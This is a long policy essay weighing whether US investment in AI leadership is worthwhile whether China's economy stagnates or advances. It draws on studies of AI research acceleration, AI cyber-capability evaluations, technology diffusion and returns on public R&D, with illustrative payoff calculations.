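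In *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, Jude Blanchette and Ryan Hass responded to claims that China has peaked by arguing that a system with deep economic troubles can remain a fierce competitor in the fields where it concentrates its resources. A government can still pay for chip factories, for example, while its property market shrinks.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours industrial policy, went further in September 2026. Its *Washington Is Still in Denial About China's Techno-Economic Challenge* accepted that China has a property bust, failing companies that banks keep alive and a low birth rate. But it argued that Beijing cares less about growth than about building capacity in key industries, and tolerates enormous waste as long as some of the money produces companies that take market share from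 the West. ITIF thinks the contest could be effectively over in 15 to 20 years, though it gives no model or calculation for that figure. It also doesn't think a lead in AI would be enough, since the United States needs industries such as batteries and steel too.

The IMF's economists see the same subsidies as a cause of the slowdown. In their view, industrial policy has brought technological advances and larger export markets, but also low returns, excess capacity and weaker productivity. Both accounts can be true, because the same subsidies may be strengthening China's technology and slowing its growth. How long China can sustain this is uncertain, but the Atlantic Council's *Why China's export-maximizing strategy is working* (2026) suggests that its repressive political system could manage the strain for far longer than expected.

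People who say that China has peaked and people who deny it are often talking about different things. China's growth rate has almost certainly peaked, and its share of the world economy may have too, but as far as this year's evidence shows, its ability to build advanced technology has not.

### Is a peaking power more dangerous?

Brands bases his warning about peaking powers on a historical pattern. He and Beckley argue that over the past 150 years, great powers that grew fast and then slowed sharply have usually become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad. Years of growth raise a country's ambitions and give it a strong military. When growth fades, its leaders expect to be weaker later and decide to take what they want while they still can.

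The reasoning depends on how leaders compare the present with the future. Suppose they think they have a 40% chance of winning a war now and a 20% chance in ten years. They have a reason to fight early that they would not have if they expected 40% at both times. But they may still stay at peace, because they would have a 60% chance of not winning even now. Declining odds make war more likely only if leaders believe their odds are declining, think they could win now and dislike what they would get from peace.

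Besides their main examples, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941, Beckley and Brands point to less familiar cases. After a depression in the 1890s, the United States annexed Hawaii and took the Philippines from Spain. Russia pushed into Manchuria as its boom faded, and by 1904 it was at war with Japan.

The two main examples support the thesis less than they first appear to. Germany's economy was growing strongly before 1914, but its generals feared that Russia would finish rearming within a few years. Japan was running out of time largely because the United States cut off its oil in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. In both cases the leaders did fear the future, which supports part of the thesis, but mainly because of what a rival was doing, not because of stagnation at home. If the same holds for China, a chip embargo could do more than a property slump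 to make its leaders feel that time is short.

*Graceful Decline?*, a 2011 article by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, examines eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power lost ground to its rivals. The declining powers usually cut their commitments and military spending, and the study shows that decline alone rarely leads to war. It does not refute Beckley and Brands, whose claim is about fast risers that slow down, because many of the countries it covers had never grown especially fast.

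Hass has also raised the question of what China's leaders believe. Beckley and Brands's thesis requires them to think that time is against them, but in 2020 Xi said that "time and momentum are on our side." This is weak evidence, since a leader might say that in public whatever he thought. If Rhodium's figures are right, China has also been through four years of growth far below the official rate without going to war over Taiwan, though four years is a short test. The danger that Beckley and Brands describe seems real but modest, and it probably depends more on the military balance and American actions than on China's growth rate.

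### The "China stagnates" half of the win-win argument

Under the argument's third premise, the only gains from American leadership efforts if China stagnates are the technology and the growth. If only China's economy stagnates, this omits most of the benefit. A China with weak growth and strong AI would still be a rival in AI, so staying ahead of it would still have some value.

Whether China's AI would stall along with its economy could change the decision to invest. In the earlier invented payoffs, investing was worth 8 if China advanced and 2 if it stagnated, and the best other use of the money was worth 3 in both cases. The 2 might apply only if AI stalls along with the economy, and investing might be worth 6 if AI advances while the economy stagnates. If q is the chance that AI keeps advancing in a stagnating economy, investing is then worth 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q, in that economy.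 This is more than the alternative's 3 whenever q is above 25%.

With q at 80%, investing is worth 5.2 if China's economy stagnates. Investing is then better than the other use whether or not the economy stagnates, so choosing it doesn't require a forecast of Chinese growth.

If China's AI is likely to advance whatever happens to its economy, that supports the win-win argument's conclusion but makes the argument less of a hedge, because it then rests mainly on the forecast that China will remain a serious competitor in AI. Chinese growth figures will do little to persuade anyone who doubts that forecast, or who doubts that staying ahead in AI is worth as much as 8 or 6.

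The danger of a peaking power lowers the payoff from investing if China's economy stagnates. In this example, investing is then worth 2.2 more than the other use. If a war would lower the payoff by 200, a measure that raised the chance of war by 1.1 percentage points would cancel that gain. Funding research or admitting more foreign engineers is very unlikely to raise it that much. Cutting off a rival's chips when its leaders already fear falling behind might, so the benefit would have to be large enough to justify the risk.

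## What American leadership is worth if China keeps advancing

In the invented payoffs, investing in American leadership was worth 8 if China kept advancing. Most of that 8 represents the benefit of staying ahead of a strong rival, which is large only if three premises hold. First, AI must add a good deal to a country's economic and military power. Second, a country that gets the best AI first must gain something that a country a few months behind does not. Third, American control of those gains must be better for Americans, and perhaps for people elsewhere, than the alternative.

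### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

The fullest recent case for all three premises is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform the economy by 2028, and the paper describes two scenarios for that year.

In the better of two scenarios, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American laboratory makes a leap in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to secure their networks and write the rules for AI, and allies and researchers are drawn to the leading side, which lengthens the lead. In the worse scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces and sells cheaper systems to much of the world. The United States has no security advantage, although it developed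 the technology first.

In Anthropic's worse scenario, the American lead over China is about the same as today's. So on Anthropic's own account, a lead of a few months is worth little, and most of the value comes from extending it to a year or more. Defending the win-win argument therefore takes more than saying that the United States will stay ahead.

Anthropic thinks the American lead can grow because Chinese laboratories are short of compute. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, according to which Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic believes Chinese laboratories have kept up by smuggling American chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, so the lead would grow if Washington stopped these practices.

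Anthropic has a stake in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese laboratories. It asks Washington to tighten their access to chips, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad, all of which would help its business. That does not make its case wrong, but Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario and no estimate of what the controls would cost. It also attributes China's closeness mainly to loopholes, whereas Kyle Chan gives Chinese researchers more credit for their own inventions.

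The premise that AI adds to national power is the easiest to defend. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also expects advanced AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. It is harder to determine how much of that power depends on being first.

### Races with and without a finish line

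In *AI Race*, a 2023 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line. The winner's victory is permanent, and it doesn't matter who was ahead at the halfway point. In an indefinite race, which has no finish line, position matters the whole time and a competitor who falls behind can recover. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which each country could always respond to the other's new battleships by building more of its own.

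The value of a lead in AI depends on whether the race has a finish line. Suppose it has one, finishing first is worth 100, and a crash programme raises America's chance of doing so from 60% to 70%. The programme is then worth 10, however far ahead the United States was along the way. If there is no finish line and each month in front is worth 1, a crash programme that gives America ten more months in front is also worth 10. But that gain disappears if the effort exhausts the country and China then spends ten months in front, with America losing as much as China gains. An all-out sprint therefore makes sense mainly when there is a finish line and it is close. If there is none, the better policy is an effort the country can sustain for decades.

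Prasad and Welch think the AI race has no definite end, and Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Both still want the United States to lead. Prasad and Welch argue that even a brief Chinese lead could be dangerous. If Xi Jinping thought China had caught up but would soon fall behind again, he might decide to move against Taiwan while he could.

Their evidence can also support the opposite worry. One of their cases is Japan in 1941, a weaker country whose leaders feared that time was against them. A large American lead in AI might put China's leaders in a similar position, so the case doesn't clearly support widening the gap.

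Another warning from the naval race is that a country can lead for years on the measure everyone is watching and then find that something else decides the next war. In an addition to the article, ChinaTalk's editor points out that navies underinvested in submarines before 1914, and that many were surprised in the Second World War by how much more aircraft carriers mattered than battleships.

### AI that speeds up AI research

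The AI race would have an end if one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage and so dominate its rivals for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it became popular among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that human-level AI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Washington then settled on restricting China's access to chips to stop it from getting there first.

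The mechanism usually proposed is AI that speeds up AI research. A lab uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. The next model arrives sooner and is better at research, so the one after that arrives even sooner. If this continues, a rival that starts a few months behind falls further behind with every round, until the leader has cyber tools or weapons that the rival cannot counter.

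METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that the first part of this has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the factor was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

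The estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR found that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Some specialists had expected much less, including AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

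Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires research to more than double in speed if compute's contribution stays the same. Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose each source used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. If compute still contributes 1, better methods have to contribute 3 to reach a total of 4, so researchers have to find them three times as fast.

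Finding new ideas takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra accounts for this and for uncertainty about the other steps, and concludes that AI may be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Staff there informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

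Her simple model also gives a reason compute could matter more in the future. If two countries have the same number of human researchers and one has seven times the compute, roughly the American advantage over China, it does about 2.6 times as much research (the square root of 7). Once AI systems do the labour, the amount of labour also depends on compute, and the ratio rises towards 7. In practice the American advantage would be smaller, because competing companies split the compute and use much of it to serve customers. Still, a follower might lack the chips to keep up even if it knew exactly what the leader had discovered.

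It is hard to tell from the usual figures whether the gap is widening. In another invented example, the leader starts six months ahead and then moves at double speed for a year, while the follower keeps the old pace. At the end, the follower would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's level. But most published estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and that figure would have risen only from six months to nine.

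The published estimates of the gap have not risen even that much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, longer than the lag it found for GLM-5.2 in July 2026. By December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held. Chinese laboratories have therefore probably sped up too, by using AI in their own work and perhaps by distilling American models. But these estimates leave out the unreleased models that METR included, so the true gap may have grown while the published one shrank.

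Dan Wang doubts that building superintelligence first would give the United States a decisive advantage. In his 2025 letter, which Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang argues that Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow closely behind an American one. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, he argues, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen replies that it mattered greatly who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but that coming second mattered less in the Cold War.

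*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) also compares a lead in AI to the American nuclear monopoly. That monopoly lasted four years, much longer than any lead in AI today, and still did not give the United States lasting dominance. The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike a bomb, may help its owner design the next one faster. Drexel also thought in June 2026 that self-improving AI was unlikely to produce a breakaway lead, partly because even optimistic researchers were growing sceptical of it. METR's estimate has since weakened that part of his argument, and Cotra points out that simply extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Drexel's observation that Chinese laboratories trail by only months still stands. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore possible, but it is hard to treat as the likely result of a lead this small.

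### Six months in cybersecurity

A short lead can matter in cybersecurity even without superintelligence. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose the United States has a model like this six months before anyone else.

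A country that leads a rival in AI can use the time before the rival catches up to defend itself. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, and it reports that Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. An intelligence agency could use the same time to enter foreign networks, copy what it finds and leave hidden ways back in, which could still work after the rival catches up.

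American leadership is also valuable because it denies China that opportunity. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had reached the level of Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. The right comparison may therefore be between being six months ahead and six months behind, a much bigger difference than between a lead and a tie.

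The window closes when open-weight models catch up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the window lasted about five months. After that, criminals and small states could run a model of that quality. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model, but nobody can do that once people have downloaded the weights.

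Attacks also become cheap. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with each of two American models, and at $46 with the Chinese GLM-5.2, which got as far as the older American model.

Defenders have less time than the six-month figure suggests, because a patch can show an attacker where the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox by working backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. Suppose that developers need two months to find and fix a flaw, and companies take another three to install the fix. Defenders would then finish a month early with a six-month lead, but a month late with a four-month lead. Those two extra months are worth a great deal, while adding two months to a year's lead would help very little. If companies installed fixes in one month, even the four-month lead would be enough.

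In October 2026, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", strained the specialists who respond to cyberattacks. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

Meanwhile, American models have advanced again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no active defenders, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The United States has thus lost one advantage after about half a year and gained another, and in an indefinite race this pattern would repeat. The value of each advantage depends entirely on what the government and companies do with it before China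 catches up.

### Inventing AI and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains power from technologies with many uses, such as electricity, mainly through diffusion, or spreading them across its whole economy, rather than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because it had more engineers who could use new machinery in many industries.

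The Second World War fits his view. The economic historian Mark Harrison found that German and Japanese forces were better early on but that the Allies' larger economies eventually overwhelmed them. Prasad and Welch cite this finding to argue that the United States must develop transformative AI first. But the Allies won through industrial scale, which China now has. It employs about 105 million people in manufacturing, compared with 13 million in the United States, according to *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

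Klaassen and McDonald apply Ding's argument to AI. They think a model close to the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, logistics, hospitals and finance, and that China may be years ahead in putting AI to use. China has more industrial robots at work than the rest of the world combined, and 260 of its hospitals use DeepSeek's models. People there are also readier to accept AI. In a 2025 survey, 72% said they trusted it, compared with 32% in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald therefore want Western governments to earn the public's trust with safety testing and protection for workers.

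Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and need little AI, and a hospital can adopt a chatbot without treating patients any better. The survey is consistent with China being ready to adopt AI, but it does not measure adoption.

Wider adoption can still outweigh a lead in model quality, as an invented example shows. If American models score 100 for quality and improve 40% of the economy's work, while Chinese models score 90 and improve 60%, multiplying the two figures gives 40 for the United States and 54 for China. The United States could draw level by raising its models' quality to 135 or by extending its existing models to 54% of its work. Anthropic accepts that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in model quality, although it ranks quality first.

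Diffusion matters less where a few users can do a great deal with the best model. A team of hackers or an AI research lab does not need the rest of the economy to adopt AI first. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy some military capabilities within weeks. That may be true of a cyberattack but is much less likely for drones, because someone has to build and test them and train soldiers to use them. A lead in frontier models is therefore worth most for cyber operations and AI research, and much less for economic growth.

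In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, forecasts an "asymmetric" bipolarity in which each country leads in a different part of AI. American companies would keep the best models and the most compute, and sell the most advanced services. Chinese companies would spread cheaper, slightly weaker technology around the world and build AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. He thinks this became more likely in December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

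Kahl and Jim Mitre had already argued, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, that there are at least five races. They separate the race to innovate from the races to bring AI into national security, the economy and the world's technology systems. If they are right, the payoff table should not have a single cell for "the United States stays ahead". Leadership measures could succeed in the race to innovate and still leave China ahead in robots, so the payoff of 8 has to reflect a mix of such outcomes.

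### Who benefits from an American lead

Anthropic's strongest reason for preferring an American lead is the risk of repression. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI could do much of that work, and China already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang. Anthropic fears that if China led, its government could make such systems cheaper and export them more widely.

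An American lead alone would not prevent this. Drexel points out that American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, and that China turned it into a tool of surveillance and censorship with help from American companies. He expects cheap Chinese models to outcompete slightly better American ones in many countries. A poorer country may get more value from a model it can download and run itself than from a stronger one it has to rent from a foreign company. Foreigners benefit from an American lead only if American companies offer them something useful on acceptable terms.

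Even for Americans, the value of the lead depends on who in the country holds it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies own the best models, and the public benefits through wages, prices, taxes and national security.

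The spending figures also suggest that companies would keep much of the lead without new federal research money. A leadership measure should get credit only for the months it adds to that lead. If the United States would be six months ahead anyway and a measure makes it eight, it gets credit for two months.

### Is the value really 8?

The value of those extra months depends heavily on how AI develops. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that strategy should allow for several possible AI futures.

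Suppose China keeps advancing, and investing is worth 4 if AI progress stays roughly steady and rivals follow within months, but 40 if AI research speeds itself up so much that the leader pulls away. If the second case has probability r, the average payoff from investing is 4 + 36r, which reaches 8 when r is about 11%.

Someone who thinks a breakaway lead is impossible should therefore use 4, so investing beats the best other use of the money only if the chance of stagnation is below 50%, the earlier threshold. Someone who puts r at 25% gets an average of 13, so investing is better unless the chance of stagnation is above about 91%. Much of the disagreement over leadership measures may come from different beliefs about r, which forecasts of the Chinese economy cannot settle.

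The payoff of 40 also depends on the leader keeping control of its own AI. If the danger of losing control halved that payoff to 20, r would have to be 25% for the average to reach 8.

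## What the same investment is worth if China stagnates

If China's AI stalls along with its economy, staying ahead is worth much less, and the hypothetical payoff from investing falls from 8 to 2. The remaining 2 is the technology's value without a strong rival to beat. The case for leadership measures then depends on that value and on whether the money would bring more if spent elsewhere.

### Absolute and relative gains

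A country keeps an absolute gain whatever happens elsewhere. A cancer drug, for example, works just as well if China falls behind. A relative gain is an advantage over someone else, such as the ability to break into a foreign army's network, which is useful because that army cannot yet do the same in return.

Many uses of AI bring both relative gains over rivals and absolute gains. A model that finds software flaws gives American spies an edge over China, and it also lets developers fix the flaws, protecting users everywhere from criminals. If China stagnates, that edge loses much of its value, but the fixes remain as useful as before. Relative gains would still matter because of Russia and criminal gangs, but staying ahead of weaker opponents takes less effort.

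If China stagnates, the absolute gains have to cover most of the cost of the investment. The best evidence on their size comes from economists who have measured how much research adds to output.

### The return on public research

The effect of government research funding on productivity is hard to measure because Congress may spend more when the economy is booming or a technology already looks promising, and productivity might have risen anyway. To address this, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reviewed every significant postwar change in the research budgets of the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They picked out the changes that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the economy and tracked business productivity for 15 years after each one. Productivity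 here means the output that extra labour and capital do not explain.

In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that when a larger civilian research budget adds 1% to the government's stock of research, productivity eventually rises by about 0.2%. The effect becomes clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of it comes from the schools, roads and power systems that states and cities build in the same years. After subtracting that part, they conclude that an extra dollar of civilian research capital adds between $1.40 and $2.10 to output every year.

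That return is so high because the stock of research capital is small, only about 6% of GDP. Adding 1% to it has a one-time cost of about 0.06% of GDP. After the subtraction, that 1% raises output by about 0.11% a year, an annual return of a little over 180%.

Research also goes out of date, losing about 16% of its value a year in the official accounts. Maintaining an extra dollar of it forever therefore costs $1 now and 16 cents every year afterwards. With a discount rate of 7%, which treats $1.07 next year as worth $1 today, the total cost is about $3.30. The benefits, at the economists' preferred return of 171%, are worth about $24.40, or roughly $7.40 for each dollar spent. The Congressional Budget Office reached $7.60 with the same discount rate.

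The estimates for defence research ranged from negative to positive, and Fieldhouse and Mertens could not distinguish any of them from zero. Much military research is secret, and most of the money goes to developing particular products instead of basic science. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to spread. Defence took about half of the federal research budget in 2024, $90 billion out of $179 billion, according to *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026).

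Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, give a more favourable picture of defence research. They studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. To isolate the effect of public spending, they used predicted changes in defence research budgets, which depend less on how promising a particular industry looks. They found that public spending led companies to spend more on their own research. Fieldhouse and Mertens saw the same response in the United States after defence increases, but it later reversed. The effect on productivity is modest. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) describes the gain found in an earlier version of Moretti's study as statistically significant but economically small. If rivalry with China steers research money towards weapons, less of its value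 is likely to survive China's decline.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also studied the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law that owed much to competition with China. The act authorised a large increase in federal research funding, but Congress still has to supply the money each year. They estimate that full funding would raise American productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more. Even if China stagnated, the civilian part alone would add over $40 billion to output in a single year at the peak, more than the act's research provisions would cost over a decade.

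Federal funding has not been certain. The administration proposed $181.4 billion for research and development for the 2026 fiscal year, 6% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

Funding could also become harder to get if China stagnates. Federal research spending fell from over 1.8% of GDP in the mid-1960s to 0.75%, and Fieldhouse and Mertens link much of the fall to waning interest in the space race and the collapse of the Soviet Union. If Congress stopped adding to the stock of research once China stagnated, and that stock went out of date at 16% a year, more than half of it would be out of date within five years. The benefits therefore depend on Congress continuing to fund the programme after the original reason for it is gone.

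### Why the next dollar may earn less

These returns are averages over more than seventy years, and Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that they may not hold in the future. A government choosing a budget needs to know the return on the next dollar, which can be much lower than the average if the best projects already have funding or if a bigger budget mostly raises the pay of the same scientists. Campbell and colleagues estimate that 54% of federal civilian research money pays for labour, so the return on extra spending depends heavily on the supply of researchers.

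Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, calculated both the average return on research and the marginal return, the return on the next dollar. They imagined that the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed where it had left off. It would save its public and private research spending, about 2.7% of GDP. But it would reach every later level of income a year late, leaving it about 1.8% poorer in every future year. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss has a present value of 36% of one year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives an average benefit of $13.30 per dollar of research.

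The method uses totals for the whole economy, so it counts failed projects as well as successful ones. It also attributes all growth to research, although new machines and buildings contribute too. After Jones and Summers added the cost of that investment, the benefit fell to about $5 per dollar. Including health improvements, which GDP largely misses, could raise it back to $10 or more.

The return on an extra dollar of research spending depends on how quickly research becomes harder as more people work on it. Under the assumptions Jones and Summers tried, that return is between 28% and 86% of the average, or $1.40 to $4.30 using the cautious average of $5. Research is still worth its cost at $1.40, but it might no longer be the best use of the money.

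Jones and Summers combine public and private research, so their approach cannot show whether government research does better or worse than average, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. The evidence from Fieldhouse and Mertens suggests that civilian government research does better. A likely reason is that 34 cents of each federal dollar for civilian research goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private dollar. Companies cannot keep most of the benefits of basic research, so they do little of it. *The public origins of American innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that innovations funded by the NIH and the NSF had the strongest links to later productivity growth. Universities and research institutes also turned public money into more growth than for-profit firms did.

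These studies are good evidence for funding medicine and basic science, but much weaker evidence for funding AI research, because none of them measures its return separately.

The case for public money is weaker still for data centres, because companies build them expecting to earn the money back. The high returns on public research come from work that companies would not have paid for. If companies plan to spend $100 billion on data centres and a $10 billion tax break persuades them to spend $105 billion, the government has given up $2 for each extra dollar of construction. Applying the $7.40 to the whole $105 billion would be wrong, because it is the return on a different kind of spending and the tax break caused only $5 billion of the construction.

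### Whether a country has to lead to benefit

Producers capture only a "minuscule" share of the benefit of their innovations, according to *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004). The NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business captured about 2.2% of the total benefit after the Second World War. Competitors copy the idea and prices fall, so nearly all of the benefit goes to users.

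On that estimate, Americans gain from American inventions mainly by using them, and they can use foreign ones too. Tim Berners-Lee, who is British, invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, and American companies built the largest businesses on it. American companies are now building on Chinese AI as well. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

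American research also raises productivity abroad. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) tracked productivity in 69 other countries after changes in American research budgets. An increase equal to 1% of the federal research stock raised foreign productivity by about 1% after 12 years. The effect peaked at about 1.8% in countries outside the OECD and at 0.7% in OECD countries, where it later faded. The United States captured at most about half of the worldwide gain from its civilian research, and the rest went to countries that were not in the lead and had not paid for the research.

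This weakens the case for leadership less than it might seem. The returns of 140% to 210% count only the American share, so foreigners' gains do not reduce them. The countries that gained most were far behind the frontier and did little research of their own, so the United States cannot expect to gain as much from copying. If Chinese research stalled, Americans would have fewer Chinese inventions to borrow, which would make American research more valuable.

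Paul Krugman made a more general argument against treating economies as rivals in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, a 1994 Foreign Affairs essay. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are rivals, he argued, because Pepsi's workers buy almost none of Coca-Cola's products, whereas countries are each other's customers and suppliers. If a foreign country becomes more productive, Americans face a stronger competitor but also get cheaper imports and a richer market for their exports. Krugman argued that American living standards depended almost entirely on American productivity, not on how it compared with Japan's. He worried that the obsession with competitiveness would lead governments to waste money and start trade wars.

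Krugman's argument supports one half of the win-win case, that productivity gains are worth having if China stagnates, because their value never depended on beating China. For the same reason, it undermines the other half by giving no economic ground for a race. He did accept that faster growth brings a country power and status, which are relative gains.

In *To Counter China, Out-Invent It*, a Foreign Affairs article reprinted in Majalla, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson take the kind of position Krugman was attacking. They warn that the United States would lose many good jobs if China led in science, and they recommend spending $100 billion a year on federal research instead of fighting a trade war. Someone who follows Krugman could support the research without accepting their reason for it.

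AI could be an exception if a few companies kept far more than 2.2% of its value. Their home country would then collect large profits and taxes from the rest of the world. Cheap open-weight models make that harder, since a company that charges too much loses business to models that customers can run themselves. But most of those models are Chinese, so if Chinese AI stalled, American companies would face less competition and might keep more.

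### The costs of the build-out

The returns on research are large partly because research is cheap, whereas the AI build-out is expensive. In CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race* (June 2026), the economist Karl Smith wrote that outpacing China would require American companies to borrow trillions of dollars. Technology companies had mostly paid for their data centres from their own earnings, but Smith expected that to end that year.

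Borrowing on that scale affects inflation and the trade deficit. Bertoldi and Buti (2026), in *US, China tech ambitions fuel costly investment race*, argue that Washington wants technological dominance, low inflation and a smaller external deficit, but cannot have all three together. A country that invests more than it saves has to finance the difference with foreign money, and so it imports more than it exports. If the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to hold down inflation, more foreign money arrives, the dollar rises and the deficit widens. If the government instead uses tariffs and a weaker dollar to reduce the deficit, prices rise.

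Higher interest rates also make it more expensive to build houses and ordinary factories. Economists call this crowding out, and it applies to physical resources as well. A transformer that goes to a data centre is unavailable to other customers until manufacturers can make more. If AI fell short of expectations, the power plants and transmission lines would still be useful for decades, but the chips, which are a large part of the cost, would be out of date within a few years.

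Delay would also reduce the $7.40 return on civilian research, which is calculated as if the benefits start immediately. If they all came ten years late, the same 7% discount rate would cut it to about $3.80.

Smith answers that the benefits of a new technology are easy to miss early on. In the early 1990s computers were widespread, but productivity was growing by barely 1.5% a year. Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve, suspected that the statistics were wrong and raised interest rates only slowly. Productivity growth then averaged 3.15% a year from 1996 to 2003. Smith estimates that this left the economy 14% larger than it would otherwise have been. Many investors lost money in the crash of 2000, but the companies and networks that survived became the basis of today's AI industry. Smith thinks the same could happen again, because programmers already do most of their work with AI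 while the official figures barely show it.

The latest figures are inconclusive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American non-farm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is better than in the early 1990s but at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI. But spending on data centres counts towards GDP as soon as companies build them, so strong growth is evidence that the build-out is large, but not that it is paying off.

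The economy depended heavily on this spending in the first half of 2025. CSIS notes that growth in that period was only 0.1% without information-processing equipment and software. The economy would not necessarily have stood still without AI, because some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere and the United States imports much of the equipment.

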